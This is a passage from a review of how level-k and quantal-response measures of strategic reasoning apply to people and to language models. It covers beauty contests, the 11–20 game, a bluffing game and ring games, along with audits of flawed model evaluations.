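The estimate of τ doubled for the same people within a few minutes. The intervals overlap, but since the students' ability had not changed, the steady fall among those who adjusted is hard to explain except by what they expected of their opponents. The table also shows that a group's τ is a poor guide to its members, since 1.62 is an average over people who responded closely to their opponents and people who apparently did not reason about them at all.

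Alaoui and Penta tested their theory on 120 students in Barcelona with a modified 11–20 game, in which a tie pays both players 10 extra tokens. This makes 11 the best response to 11, so the levels no longer cycle. They divided the students into two groups, either by subject (mathematics and sciences against humanities) or by score on a test of logic puzzles, and told each student which group the opponent came from. The science students and high scorers asked for 17.3 on average against their own group and 17.7 against the other, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The humanities students and low scorers asked for about 16.9 against either group, which by the usual count gives them the higher level.

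Raising the bonus for undercutting from 20 tokens to 80 lowered average requests by 0.5 to 1.4. Alaoui and Penta argue that higher stakes make further steps of reasoning worth taking. But a larger bonus could also lower requests without any extra thought, because a player unsure what the opponent will do risks less, relative to the bonus, by giving up a token or two. In nearly all versions the equilibrium request, 11, earned least, and the best request was 17 or 18.

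Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, argue that a player may stop short of equilibrium because they doubt that the other player is rational, and that such doubts can take reasoning too. In their example, the second player has the same payoffs in two games, while the first player's payoffs move to differently labelled actions. A second player who thinks the first has no method at all will choose the same action in both games. One who is certain that the first player maximises payoffs will choose b in the first game and a in the second. One who allows a one-in-five chance that the first player follows some odd rule, such as picking any action that might pay a lucky 6, will choose d and then a. This last player doesn't assume full rationality but has still worked out how the change in the other's payoffs matters. In the experiment,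 at least 60 percent of subjects showed a similar gap between how far they reasoned and how much rationality they assumed, and they earned more on average than the others.

That 60 percent does not consist of people who could have reasoned one level higher. The approach goes back to *Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016). In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) note that it treats any response to payoffs as a sign of ability, whether or not the response is rational. Alaoui and Penta use a narrower notion of capacity. To test for it, they gave 80 students a tutorial on how perfectly rational players would reach 11 in the modified game, then had them play against people who had not received the tutorial. If a student had asked for 18 only because they expected their opponent to ask for 19, the tutorial should not change their choice, since the opponents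 are the same as before.

Requests against opponents from the student's own group fell by 0.71 among the science students and high scorers and by 0.85 among the humanities students and low scorers. Among the humanities students and low scorers who faced the other group, requests fell by 1.92, so at least some of these students had been playing at the limit of their capacity. The science students and high scorers did not change significantly against the group they regarded as weaker, as they would have if the tutorial had simply drawn everyone towards 11. The formula predicts this, because capacity does not limit a player who expects little of the opponent. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* also finds limits of ability, using games in which acting at the same level required one extra step of reasoning. It classed more than half of the level-2 and level-3 players as unable to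 take that step.

Among people, a level reflects capacity in some players and beliefs about the opponent in others. In the two-player beauty contest, however, 0 never loses, so no belief about the opponent can justify choosing a high number. The low τ that Kader and Lee found for their standard models in this game therefore cannot be a sign of shrewd judgement about the opponent.

### Language models with an assigned opponent

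In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tried to separate capacity from belief in eight language models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. They used the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a new game that could not have appeared in the models' training data. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.25.

The new game is a table of six actions for each player, with no story. In each cell, both players receive the same payoff. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, with payoffs of 96 and 94. If level 0 picks at random, the row player chooses C, B, D, E, F and A at levels 1 to 6 respectively, so each of these levels has its own action. At higher levels, the choice alternates between F and A.

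The first experiment told each model its opponent's level and checked whether it chose the best response. Most models could do this at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models did it more reliably than the others. The errors were concentrated in the beauty contest, which had a target of 0.9 times the average and a range from 1,250 to 8,761. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute them largely to arithmetic, because accuracy often improved when they accepted answers within 10 percent of the correct one instead of 5. But with a multiplier of 0.9, the guess for the next level up is exactly 10 percent lower, so the looser standard also accepts answers from a model that made no arithmetic errors but went one step too far.

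These results show that the models can carry out many steps of reasoning when told the opponent's level. In Alaoui and Penta's account, players compute best responses easily, and their capacity is limited by whether it occurs to them that the opponent might take another step too. A prompt that states the opponent's level gives the model that idea, so the results don't quite show capacity in this sense.

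### Free play and overthinking

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then ran each model 100 times in the same version of the beauty contest, asking it to show its reasoning but not telling it how deeply its opponents reason. A player who starts from the middle of the range, about 5,005, guesses 3,649 at level 3 and 3,284 at level 4. The player could take 13 steps before reaching the equilibrium, which is the minimum of 1,250.

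| Model | Most common level | τ from choices | Step at which the final answer first appears | Total steps written | Runs with overthinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
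| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Six of the eight models most often stopped at level 3 or 4, well below the level most could reach when assigned an opponent. For most of the eight, the number of steps they wrote out closely matches the level of their choices. It does not for o3-mini, whose usual guess was at level 9 after only about three written steps.

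The last column is the most useful evidence for the belief view. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli say that a model overthinks when it writes its final answer in its reasoning, continues to further steps, and then returns to that answer. In one run, Claude 3.7 in thinking mode worked down to 3,285 and then went back to 3,650, saying that most players would use levels 1 to 3. In another, it reached 3,285 and moved up to 3,424 as a reply to a realistic mix of players. Inability to take the next step cannot explain a model's choice when the model has already written that step down. If the written reason is the real one, as the researchers acknowledge they have to assume, the choice reflects what the model expects of its opponents.

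Only three models, o3 and the two versions of Claude, did this in more than a fifth of runs. DeepSeek R1 almost never reasoned past the level of its answer, so its level 3 could equally reflect a belief about people or the level at which it usually stops reasoning.

### Naming the opponent

If a level records what the model expects of its opponent, changing the opponent should change the level. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested this by telling the models who they were playing. The table gives the mean step at which the final answer first appeared, and an asterisk marks cases where the most common response was to jump straight to the equilibrium.

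| Model | Not stated | Human | Language model | Expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.18 | 2.26 | 9.58* | 10.00* | 10.00* |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 3.75 | 2.48 | 4.06 | 7.91* | 10.00* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 3.91 | 10.00* | 10.00* |
| o3-mini | 10.00* | 3.60 | 10.00* | 10.00* | 10.00* |
| Claude 3.7 | 3.23 | 2.77 | 3.76 | 5.95 | 10.00* |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.19* | 5.33 | 10.00* | 10.00* | 10.00* |
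| Qwen 3 32B | 3.69 | 2.93 | 10.00* | 10.00* | 10.00* |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 7.60* | 2.12 | 10.00* | 5.80 | 10.00* |

These figures are not comparable with the τ values from free play. The τ values come from the numbers the models chose, while these figures give the step at which the chosen number first appeared in the written reasoning. The game is also different, since this one is the standard two-thirds beauty contest. o3 has a τ of 3.6 in the first table and a mean step of 2.18 in the second, but this does not mean that it reasoned less deeply the second time.

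The researchers capped the measure at 10 and evidently scored a jump to equilibrium as 10, so o3's 9.58 is not a count of steps either. If o3 stopped at step 2 whenever it did not jump, it jumped in about 95 percent of runs.

In the table, all eight models stopped earliest, or nearly so, against a human and went to the equilibrium against themselves. A model's ability does not change when the prompt replaces "human" with "language model", so a fixed capacity cannot explain o3's move from step 2 to the equilibrium. When the prompt did not describe the opponents, o3 behaved much as it did against humans, while o3-mini went straight to the equilibrium. Ranking the two by level would therefore partly reflect what each assumes about opponents the prompt does not describe.

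The smaller shifts are more informative than the jumps. DeepSeek R1 rose from level 2.32 against humans to 3.91 against language models, and Claude 3.7 in thinking mode rose from 2.48 to 4.06. In some of the written reasoning, the stated rationale is that other language models will probably reach level 3 or 4, so the best strategy is to go one level deeper. The belief view predicts this kind of adjustment, which cannot come from simply recalling that the answer to the game is 0.

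### People who play against language models

People also choose differently when they learn that their opponents are language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 university students play a three-player beauty contest for money, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The mean guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 on average.

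The students always played against the models after playing against people, so some of the fall could be due to practice. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions before the game against people and so had less left to learn. In those sessions, the difference in means was 4.1 and no longer statistically significant, and the rise in guesses of 0, from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, was borderline significant.

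The students' explanations show that different beliefs about an opponent can produce the same level. Of the 11 who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by all choosing the same number and sharing the prize. A level-k fit would give both groups the same very high level, although the second group did not reach 0 through step-by-step reasoning.

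Both groups were also wrong about the models, which each guessed 50 when the researchers gave them the game. The students who guessed 0 won despite their mistaken belief, because the target was then 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. On the belief view, a high level shows only that a player expects a lot of the opponent, and that expectation can be badly mistaken.

### A belief or a familiar word

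A simpler possible explanation for the jump to equilibrium against an expert is word association. Writing about the beauty contest often pairs expert or fully rational players with the answer 0, so the word "expert" in a prompt could make that answer more likely even if the model forms no expectation about what the other players will do.

The 11–20 game gives some support to this. DeepSeek V3 mentioned Nash, the standard equilibrium concept, in 466 of 500 runs. In 363 of those, it then asked for 11 to 14 shekels, amounts that nobody requests in equilibrium. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average, and anything lower earns less. So in those runs the model named the concept without working out what such an opponent would do and responding to it. In one of its answers, o3-mini correctly described the opponent's mixture of requests from 15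 to 20, noted that all six earn the same on average, and settled on 15 as the natural choice. That choice responds to a belief about the opponent, though the model probably recalled the belief instead of deriving it. Counting down from 20 would misread the choice as five steps of reasoning.

Association does not explain everything in the table of opponents either. Claude 3.7 most often stopped at level 4 against an expert, and Mistral Small stopped earlier against an expert than against an opponent that the prompt did not describe. The new matrix game should help, since no textbook gives its answer. But against an expert the models leaned towards the action with the highest payoff, which a player can find without thinking about the opponent.

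Agranov and colleagues' mixed groups would make a better test. Suppose a model faces ten opponents. Some are ordinary people, whom it expects to guess 33. The rest are experts, whose guesses come from an earlier game among themselves and whom it expects to have guessed 0. The model's best reply is 2/31 of the sum of its opponents' guesses, which falls from 21.3 with no experts to 19.2 with one, 10.6 with five and 2.1 with nine. If the model is replying to what it expects of its opponents, its answers should roughly match these values. If it reacts only to the word "expert", its answer should drop sharply as soon as the first expert appears.

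A second test would keep the word "expert" but fix the opponents' behaviour. The prompt could say that the ten opponents are experts and that their guesses, already submitted, average 30. The best reply is then 19.4, so any shift from there towards 0 would come from the label. A third test would follow Alaoui and Penta, who had some students play against a number that their opponent had chosen in a game with somebody else. The model could play against a number that an expert had chosen in a game with schoolchildren. The expert should not have guessed 0 in that game, so a model that considers what the expert believed should not guess 0 either.

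Researchers could also ask the model what it expects the others to guess, and check whether its choice is the best reply. The word "expert" might prompt both answers, though, so a match would not show that the expectation drives the choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of three models with downloadable weights, finds that the beliefs encoded in a model's internal activity can be much more accurate than the ones it states. A mismatch would therefore be inconclusive too, since the model might hold a usable estimate of its opponents' guesses but report a different one. To show that such an estimate drives the choice, researchers would have to change it inside the model without changing the prompt, and see whether the guess moves to the new best reply.

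## The view that a fitted level only summarises choice frequencies

Suppose a language model answers the two-thirds beauty contest with 22 in 70 percent of runs and with 33 in the rest. A researcher can report that the model is 70 percent level 2 and 30 percent level 1, but someone who knew only how often it gave each number would predict its next hundred answers just as well. On the frequency view, a fitted level or precision is only a compact summary of such percentages.

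The best evidence for this view comes from Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), who corrected their own work. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* re-examined 1,855 games that seven language models played in February 2026. Their first release had presented λ, the precision in quantal response, as a measure of strategic sophistication. Researchers often interpret λ as they do a level, as a sign of how well a player reasons about payoffs and opponents, although it is a different quantity.

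### A bluffing game

In their game, Strategic Claim, each of two players privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. Claiming more than the true number is a bluff. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges the other's claim if it reaches that threshold. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and in a tie each player earns 1. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 and the claimant gains 2. A game lasts ten rounds.

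Playing well seems to require a model of the opponent. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, challenging it gains 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is one-third. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players with a 1 claim 5 or 6, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. The probability that a player holds a 6 and claims it is then 1/6, and the probability that a player holds a 1 and claims 6 is 1/12. One-third of claims of 6 are therefore bluffs, so challenging them gains nothing on average. Overall, players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two-thirds of the time.

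### Fitting λ to the claims

To fit λ, the researchers needed an expected payoff for every claim, which depends on how likely the player thinks a challenge is. They assumed this belief instead of estimating it. It starts at 40 percent. After each round it moves two-fifths of the way towards 60 percent if the opponent's threshold was 5 or lower, and towards 20 percent otherwise. Given a belief γ, the assumed payoff is (1 − γ)(c + 2) − 4γ for a bluff of c and v + 0.6γ for an honest claim of v. They then searched for the λ that made the recorded claims most likely.

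These payoffs differ from those of the game the models played. In the formula, the payoff is the claimed number, plus 2 for an unchallenged bluff, but in the real game the number itself adds nothing to the payoff. Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose that they kept the formula from the first release.

The results show that λ may have little to do with strategy. Among the five models with usable data, GPT-4o-mini has the highest λ, 1.11, yet it bluffs least often, in 11 percent of the rounds when its number was 3 or lower. At the starting belief, the formula makes honesty the best choice for every number from 3 to 6. A model that nearly always claims its true number can therefore appear to respond sharply to payoffs even if it ignores them.

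In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the six models with usable replies cooperated in 85 to 99.5 percent of rounds, yet all have a λ of 0, the value for a player who chooses either move with equal probability. The assumed payoffs favour defecting against an opponent who has been cooperating. Any positive λ therefore fits steady cooperation worse than zero does, and the search stops at zero.

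Pechon-Elkins and Chun now call λ a reduced-form statistic, meaning that it summarises how sharply choices vary with an assumed payoff formula but does not represent how the model decides. The fit also treats rounds as independent, although a model can learn during a game.

λ has no natural scale either. Under quantal response, the odds of choosing action a over action b are

P(a) / P(b) = exp(λ(u_a − u_b)).

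Multiplying every payoff by s turns the difference into s(u_a − u_b). If the player's choices stay the same, the odds must also stay the same, so λ′s = λ and the new precision is λ′ = λ/s. Counting GPT-4o-mini's payoffs in hundredths of a point would change its λ from 1.11 to 0.0111 without changing any claim.

To make λ unitless, the researchers also multiply it by the average gap between the best and worst payoffs available to the model. The product is 3.80 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.77 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It still depends on the assumed beliefs and payoffs, and on the sampling temperature. The researchers have withdrawn the first release's comparisons with human values of λ.

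### A fixed bluffing rate as a rival

If λ captured something about reasoning, it should help predict new choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this on the decision whether to bluff with a 1, 2 or 3. They fitted each candidate to 70 percent of the games and scored it on the other 30 percent, using five splits. The score is the average logarithm of the probability the candidate gave to the model's actual choice. A coin toss scores −0.693, the logarithm of one-half, and scores closer to zero are better.

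| Model | Bluffing rate (%) | Model's own fixed rate | Fixed rate of 2/3 | Quantal response | Equilibrium for each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2 | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 | −7.191 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.0 | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 | −6.410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.1 | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 | −6.156 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.1 | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 | −7.645 |
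| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9 | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 | −10.032 |

A single bluffing rate for each model, which ignores payoffs and opponents, predicts better than quantal response for all five models. Quantal response is hardly better than a coin toss because its fitted λ on this decision is zero or close to it for almost every model. A constant rate of two-thirds, the equilibrium's average, is slightly ahead for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, but within the margin of error, and it does well only for models that happen to bluff at about that rate.

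The last column exaggerates how badly the equilibrium does. The equilibrium allows no errors, so the researchers gave every choice it rules out a probability of one in a million, and a few such choices lower its score sharply. Some of those choices also wouldn't have reduced a player's average points against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. For example, a player with a 3 averages 0.25 points whether they claim 3, 4, 5 or 6.

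Even so, the models made the equilibrium choice between bluffing and honesty only 29 to 56 percent of the time. Claude Haiku bluffed more often as its number rose, from 50 percent of the time with a 1 to 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3. A single fixed rate also fails to capture this pattern, but a separate rate for each number would capture it, still without any reference to an opponent.

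Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggest that the mixed pattern of best fits that Jia and colleagues found across language models may have a similar explanation. If researchers compare only strategic models, one of them will always fit best, even when the language models differ only in habit.

### Empty replies recorded as choices

Researchers can fit a λ even when a model made no choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, usually used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The parser, the software that extracts the answer from a reply, then silently filled in a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 rows and in 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. The first release reported a λ for both models, but those values reflected the parser's default answer.

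In the prisoner's dilemma, 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves were empty replies that the parser recorded as defection. The first release reported a λ of 1.10 for the model in this game and described its defections as strategically timed. In a sealed-bid auction, the parser's default was the equilibrium bid, half of what the item was worth to the player, so a model that never answered would have appeared to play perfectly.

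The empty replies also created a false match with theory. The first release used the wrong payoffs to predict a bluffing rate of 34 percent for players with low numbers, and it reported that the models converged on this rate. The observed rate in the last two rounds is 34.4 percent with the parser's claims included and 51.5 percent without them. The correct equilibrium rate is 66.7 percent.

An estimator receives only a list of actions, so it cannot detect such a fault. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses a similar rule in its prisoner's dilemma, where the software records defection if it cannot read a reply after one retry.

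### The same payoffs in different words

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had two models play Strategic Claim against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the game, all with the same payoffs: the original, a formal academic version and a bare statement of the payoffs. Over ten games per description, GPT-4o-mini bluffed with low numbers 8 percent of the time under the original, 67 percent under the formal version and 65 percent under the bare one. Claude Haiku did so 58 or 59 percent of the time under all three.

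So any parameter fitted to GPT-4o-mini's choices in the original games describes its play under that wording. The reason for the jump is less clear. Unlike the other two descriptions, the original used the word "bluff", with a worked example, and did not display the range of claims open to the player in each round. Either difference could have changed how acceptable or obvious a high claim seemed. The wording could also have changed what the model expected of its opponent, as the belief view would suggest.

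The first release wrongly reported that the new descriptions stopped both models from bluffing. The logs for those games lacked a field that the analysis needed, and the analysis counted the missing data as a bluffing rate of zero.

### Recalled answers

A model could also produce sensible-looking frequencies by recalling the usual answer to a familiar game, much as Teo suggests. Changing the game's payoffs can reveal such recall. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) triples the points at stake in rock-paper-scissors when rock meets paper. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, rock now earns s − 3p on average, paper earns 3r − s and scissors earns p − r. In equilibrium all three averages are zero, so r and p are one-fifth and s is three-fifths.

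Many of the models played each move about a third of the time, which is the equilibrium of the ordinary game. An opponent who always chose paper could beat such a player by 0.67 points a round. A level-k analysis that treats random play as level 0 would put these models at level 0, although they may have been reproducing a very sophisticated player's answer to the ordinary game.

The stronger models adapted better. Georgousis and colleagues also gave a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually achieved the maximum score against copies of themselves. The researchers interpret this as a response to the new incentives, but these models had already cooperated with their copies in the original game, so their choices hardly changed. Their play against scripted opponents is better evidence,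 because they rarely cooperated with those opponents under the original payoffs and did so much more often under the new ones.

Earlier studies found similar signs of habit. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 "tends to confuse all games for the Prisoner's Dilemma". *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) finds that each model family keeps a stable style of play across rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, as fixed habits would produce.

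In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided familiar games by giving Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, random payoff tables for zero-sum games. They asked it for both players' equilibrium probabilities and counted an answer as a success if the two players' possible gains from deviating added up to less than a fifth of the range of payoffs. When they counted the best of four attempts, the model solved 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. A simple rule, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, solved 72, 74 and 28 percent respectively.

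Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success rate with two actions from 34 to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was matching templates, and they contrast its failures with its perfect accuracy on textbook games. That contrast does not isolate the effect of memory, because a random table can be harder to solve than a textbook game as well as less familiar. The model also had to answer in a strict format without showing its working. Under the same rules, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8 percent of the time.

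After training on solved games with two or three actions, the small model solved 61 percent of games with five, so it had learned more than a list of answers. It also solved 95 percent of games where the researchers had hidden a three-action game inside a twelve-action one by adding useless actions. The textbook method is to rule out the row player's useless actions, and then those that the column player would reject knowing this, which requires reasoning about another player. But the added rows had unusually low payoffs and the added columns unusually high ones, so the model might have learned simply to ignore extreme numbers, which would give the same answers.

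### "As if" models

In economics, level-k and quantal response models describe players who choose *as if* they reasoned in steps or weighed payoffs, and the models can be useful even if no player does either. Pechon-Elkins and Chun place their work in this tradition. On this view, a language model can have a strategic level even if it recalls its answer.

An "as if" model must still predict choices, which is hard to show within a single game. With enough answers, no level model can predict better than a record of how often each answer occurs. A level adds something only if it carries over to another game or opponent. Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison showed that levels do carry over to some extent for people. Kader and Lee's estimates for language models carry over badly, and several fell to zero when the game changed.

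The result from Strategic Claim is also narrow. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested quantal response there with the wrong payoffs and with beliefs they had assumed, and it failed. They acknowledge that the validity of the payoff formula limits what can be inferred from λ. They did not test a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model. Their test also offered only two actions, bluffing and honesty, so it cannot separate levels as Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's matrix game does.

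The models also may not have bluffed at fixed rates. Claude Haiku bluffed with low numbers 73 percent of the time across all its opponents, but 59 percent against itself in the framing test's original version. It may have been adjusting to its opponents, but these games weren't designed to test that. Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that showing it would require opponents that follow a script. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses such a design, in which models play rock-paper-scissors against a program set to one of three levels.

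Memory of famous games is also only a partial explanation. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) had nine models play 50 newly generated card games, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The newer frontier models still scored higher on average, although better play does not establish that a model reasons about its opponent.

Evidence other than the choices themselves could help test this view. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model through a repeated prisoner's dilemma and, after each sentence of the model's reasoning, estimates the probability that the model assigns to a particular type of opponent. Two models with identical choice frequencies could differ greatly on this measure.

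Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that several models went further down the levels when the prompt described the opponent as a language model instead of a person. This finding is the hardest for the frequency view to explain, because choice frequencies can summarise the new answers once they are collected but give no reason to expect the change or its direction.

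## Can an action show which level produced it?

Researchers can recover a player's level from its actions only if different levels act differently, and in several standard games some levels act the same. In the 11–20 game, a level-9 player asks for 11. The best reply to 11 is 20, so a level-10 player asks for 20, just like a player who has not thought about the opponent at all. This overlap matters little in studies of people, because nobody expects a person to reason through ten steps. Level 10 is harder to rule out in advance for a language model.

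Overlap can also start much earlier. Suppose two players each claim some of ten identical items. If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. If level 0 claims 7, level 1 claims the remaining 3, level 2 claims 7, and higher levels keep alternating between 3 and 7. If level 0 claims 5, all levels claim 5. Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar derive this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* from a simplified version of a negotiation game that Zhang, Mao and colleagues used. The original game had alternating offers, and Zhang, Mao and colleagues set the depth of reasoning themselves, so the overlap would mislead only someone trying to infer the depth from the claims.

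A different problem in the beauty contest is that a level doesn't always imply a single guess. Suppose a player in a large group is sure that everyone else will guess 50. The target is then 33.3, and any guess between 16.7 and 50 wins the whole prize because it is closer to the target than 50 is. A guess of 22, which researchers usually assign to level 2, is therefore as good for this level-1 player as 33. To get one guess per level, researchers assume that players aim at the target itself. Aiming at the target would be the best choice if players were paid more for guessing closer to it.

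A guess of 0 is ambiguous too. With two players, 0 can never lose, so a player can choose it without thinking about the opponent. In larger groups, a player can reach 0 through many steps of reasoning, or by noticing that if everyone guesses the same number x, then x must equal two-thirds of x, so x is 0. A language model may also have memorized the answer.

### A condition for telling levels apart

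Zhang and Sarkar state the requirement formally. Let a(0) be the level-0 anchor, and let a(k) be the best response to a(k−1). A game distinguishes levels up to K if

a(i) ≠ a(j) whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K.

In a game with a limited number of actions, the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat one. If the sequence passes through n different actions before the first repeat, K is at most n − 1. The 11–20 game has ten possible requests and meets the condition up to level 9.

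Even when only one level would choose an action, a player who chooses it may not have reasoned in levels. In the 11–20 game, only level 5 asks for 15, but a player in equilibrium also asks for 15 a quarter of the time. Some other kinds of play can be detected if the game includes actions that match no level. In Zhang and Sarkar's modified version, players choose from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less. The levels choose 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50, so a player who chooses 65 did not follow any of them. In the original game, every request matches a level, even if it is a pure guess.

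Zhang and Sarkar also adapt a game much like the division game above, in which two players each demand between 1 and 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands total more than 20, the player with the smaller demand still receives 80 percent of that demand. Undercutting the opponent by 1 is now the best reply to a high demand, so demands fall by one per level from 20 to 11. Against 11, undercutting to 10 earns 8, while a demand of 9 is compatible with the opponent's and earns 9. Level 10 therefore demands 9, and after that the levels alternate between 11 and 9. With this change to the payoffs, the deepest level that the game can distinguish rises from 1 to 10.

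### Ring 11–20

In these adapted games, a model can find the right answer for a deep level without working through the levels below it. For example, once it finds that level 1 in the modified 11–20 game chooses 68, it can guess that each level subtracts 2 and compute level 9's choice as 70 − 18 = 52. Zhang and Sarkar designed a new game, Ring 11–20, to detect this shortcut.

Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. Players earn the number they choose, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's. A level 0 player chooses 20, the largest number. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level lower, so expects them to choose the same number.

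The last column of the table shows how sure a player must be of the relevant neighbour's choice before the level's action beats taking 20. The calculation leaves out the small chance of earning the other bonus.

| Level | Expected from both neighbours | Best response | Payoff | Confidence needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 | 30 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 | 60 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 | 90 |
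| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 67 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 80 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | 33 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 | 40 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 | 70 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | – |

The first three levels each subtract 3. At level 4, subtracting 3 again would give 8, which pays 18 with the bonus. Choosing 20 pays 20, and choosing 18 pays 21 because it is 7 more than the right neighbour's 11, so the best response jumps up to 18. In effect, each level moves three places back around a circle of the numbers from 11 to 20. Since 3 and 10 have no common factor above 1, the sequence visits all ten numbers before it returns to 20.

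A model that only continued the early pattern would answer 20, 17, 14, 11, 8, 5, 2. No level produces 8, 5 or 2, so those answers would reveal the shortcut. This test detects extrapolation from the first few steps, but a model that discovered the circular rule could still find the level 9 answer without reasoning through the lower levels.

The ring also has a weakness, shown in the last column. A player who is 80 percent sure that both neighbours are at level 2 would do better to take 20 than to choose 11, and a researcher would then place that player at level 0. In the original 11–20 game, undercutting beats taking 20 once the player's confidence exceeds a threshold of between 5 and 45 percent, depending on the level. The ring is therefore better suited to experiments that tell the model exactly how its neighbours reason, as one of Zhang and Sarkar's conditions does, than to experiments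 that leave it to guess.

### Orders of rationality in people

Zhang and Sarkar took the idea of a ring from Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015), which used it to avoid assuming any level-0 anchor. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) describes the design. Four players each choose among three actions. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does.

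Each person plays all four positions in two games. The payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 are the same in both, but player 4's best action changes. A rational person will therefore switch actions when playing position 4. In position 3, the person has a reason to switch only if they believe that player 4 is rational. In position 2, they must also believe that player 3 believes this, and in position 1 they need one more belief of this kind. Economists call these successive requirements orders of rationality.

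Kneeland found that 93 percent of people were at least first-order rational, 71 percent at least second-order, 44 percent at least third-order and 22 percent at least fourth-order. By subtraction, 22 percent stopped at the first order, 27 percent at the second and 22 percent at the third.

These figures rest on the assumption that people of a low order ignore changes in payoffs far from their own position. Chen and colleagues note that in another experiment, more than three-quarters of subjects changed actions between two identical ring games. Some switching that looks like reasoning may therefore be chance. Anyone who gives the ring games to a language model should repeat an identical game to measure how often its answer changes by chance.

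An order of rationality is also weaker evidence of how a player reasoned than a level seems to be. Chen and colleagues use a two-player game in which each person picks a number from 1 to 100 and earns more the closer their number is to half of the other player's. Numbers above 50 are never sensible. Numbers from 26 to 50 fit the first order but not the second, those from 14 to 25 fit the second but not the third, and those from 8 to 13 fit the third but not the fourth. Someone who chooses 1 appears to be at the highest order, but may have reasoned only one step after guessing, for whatever reason, that the opponent would choose 2.

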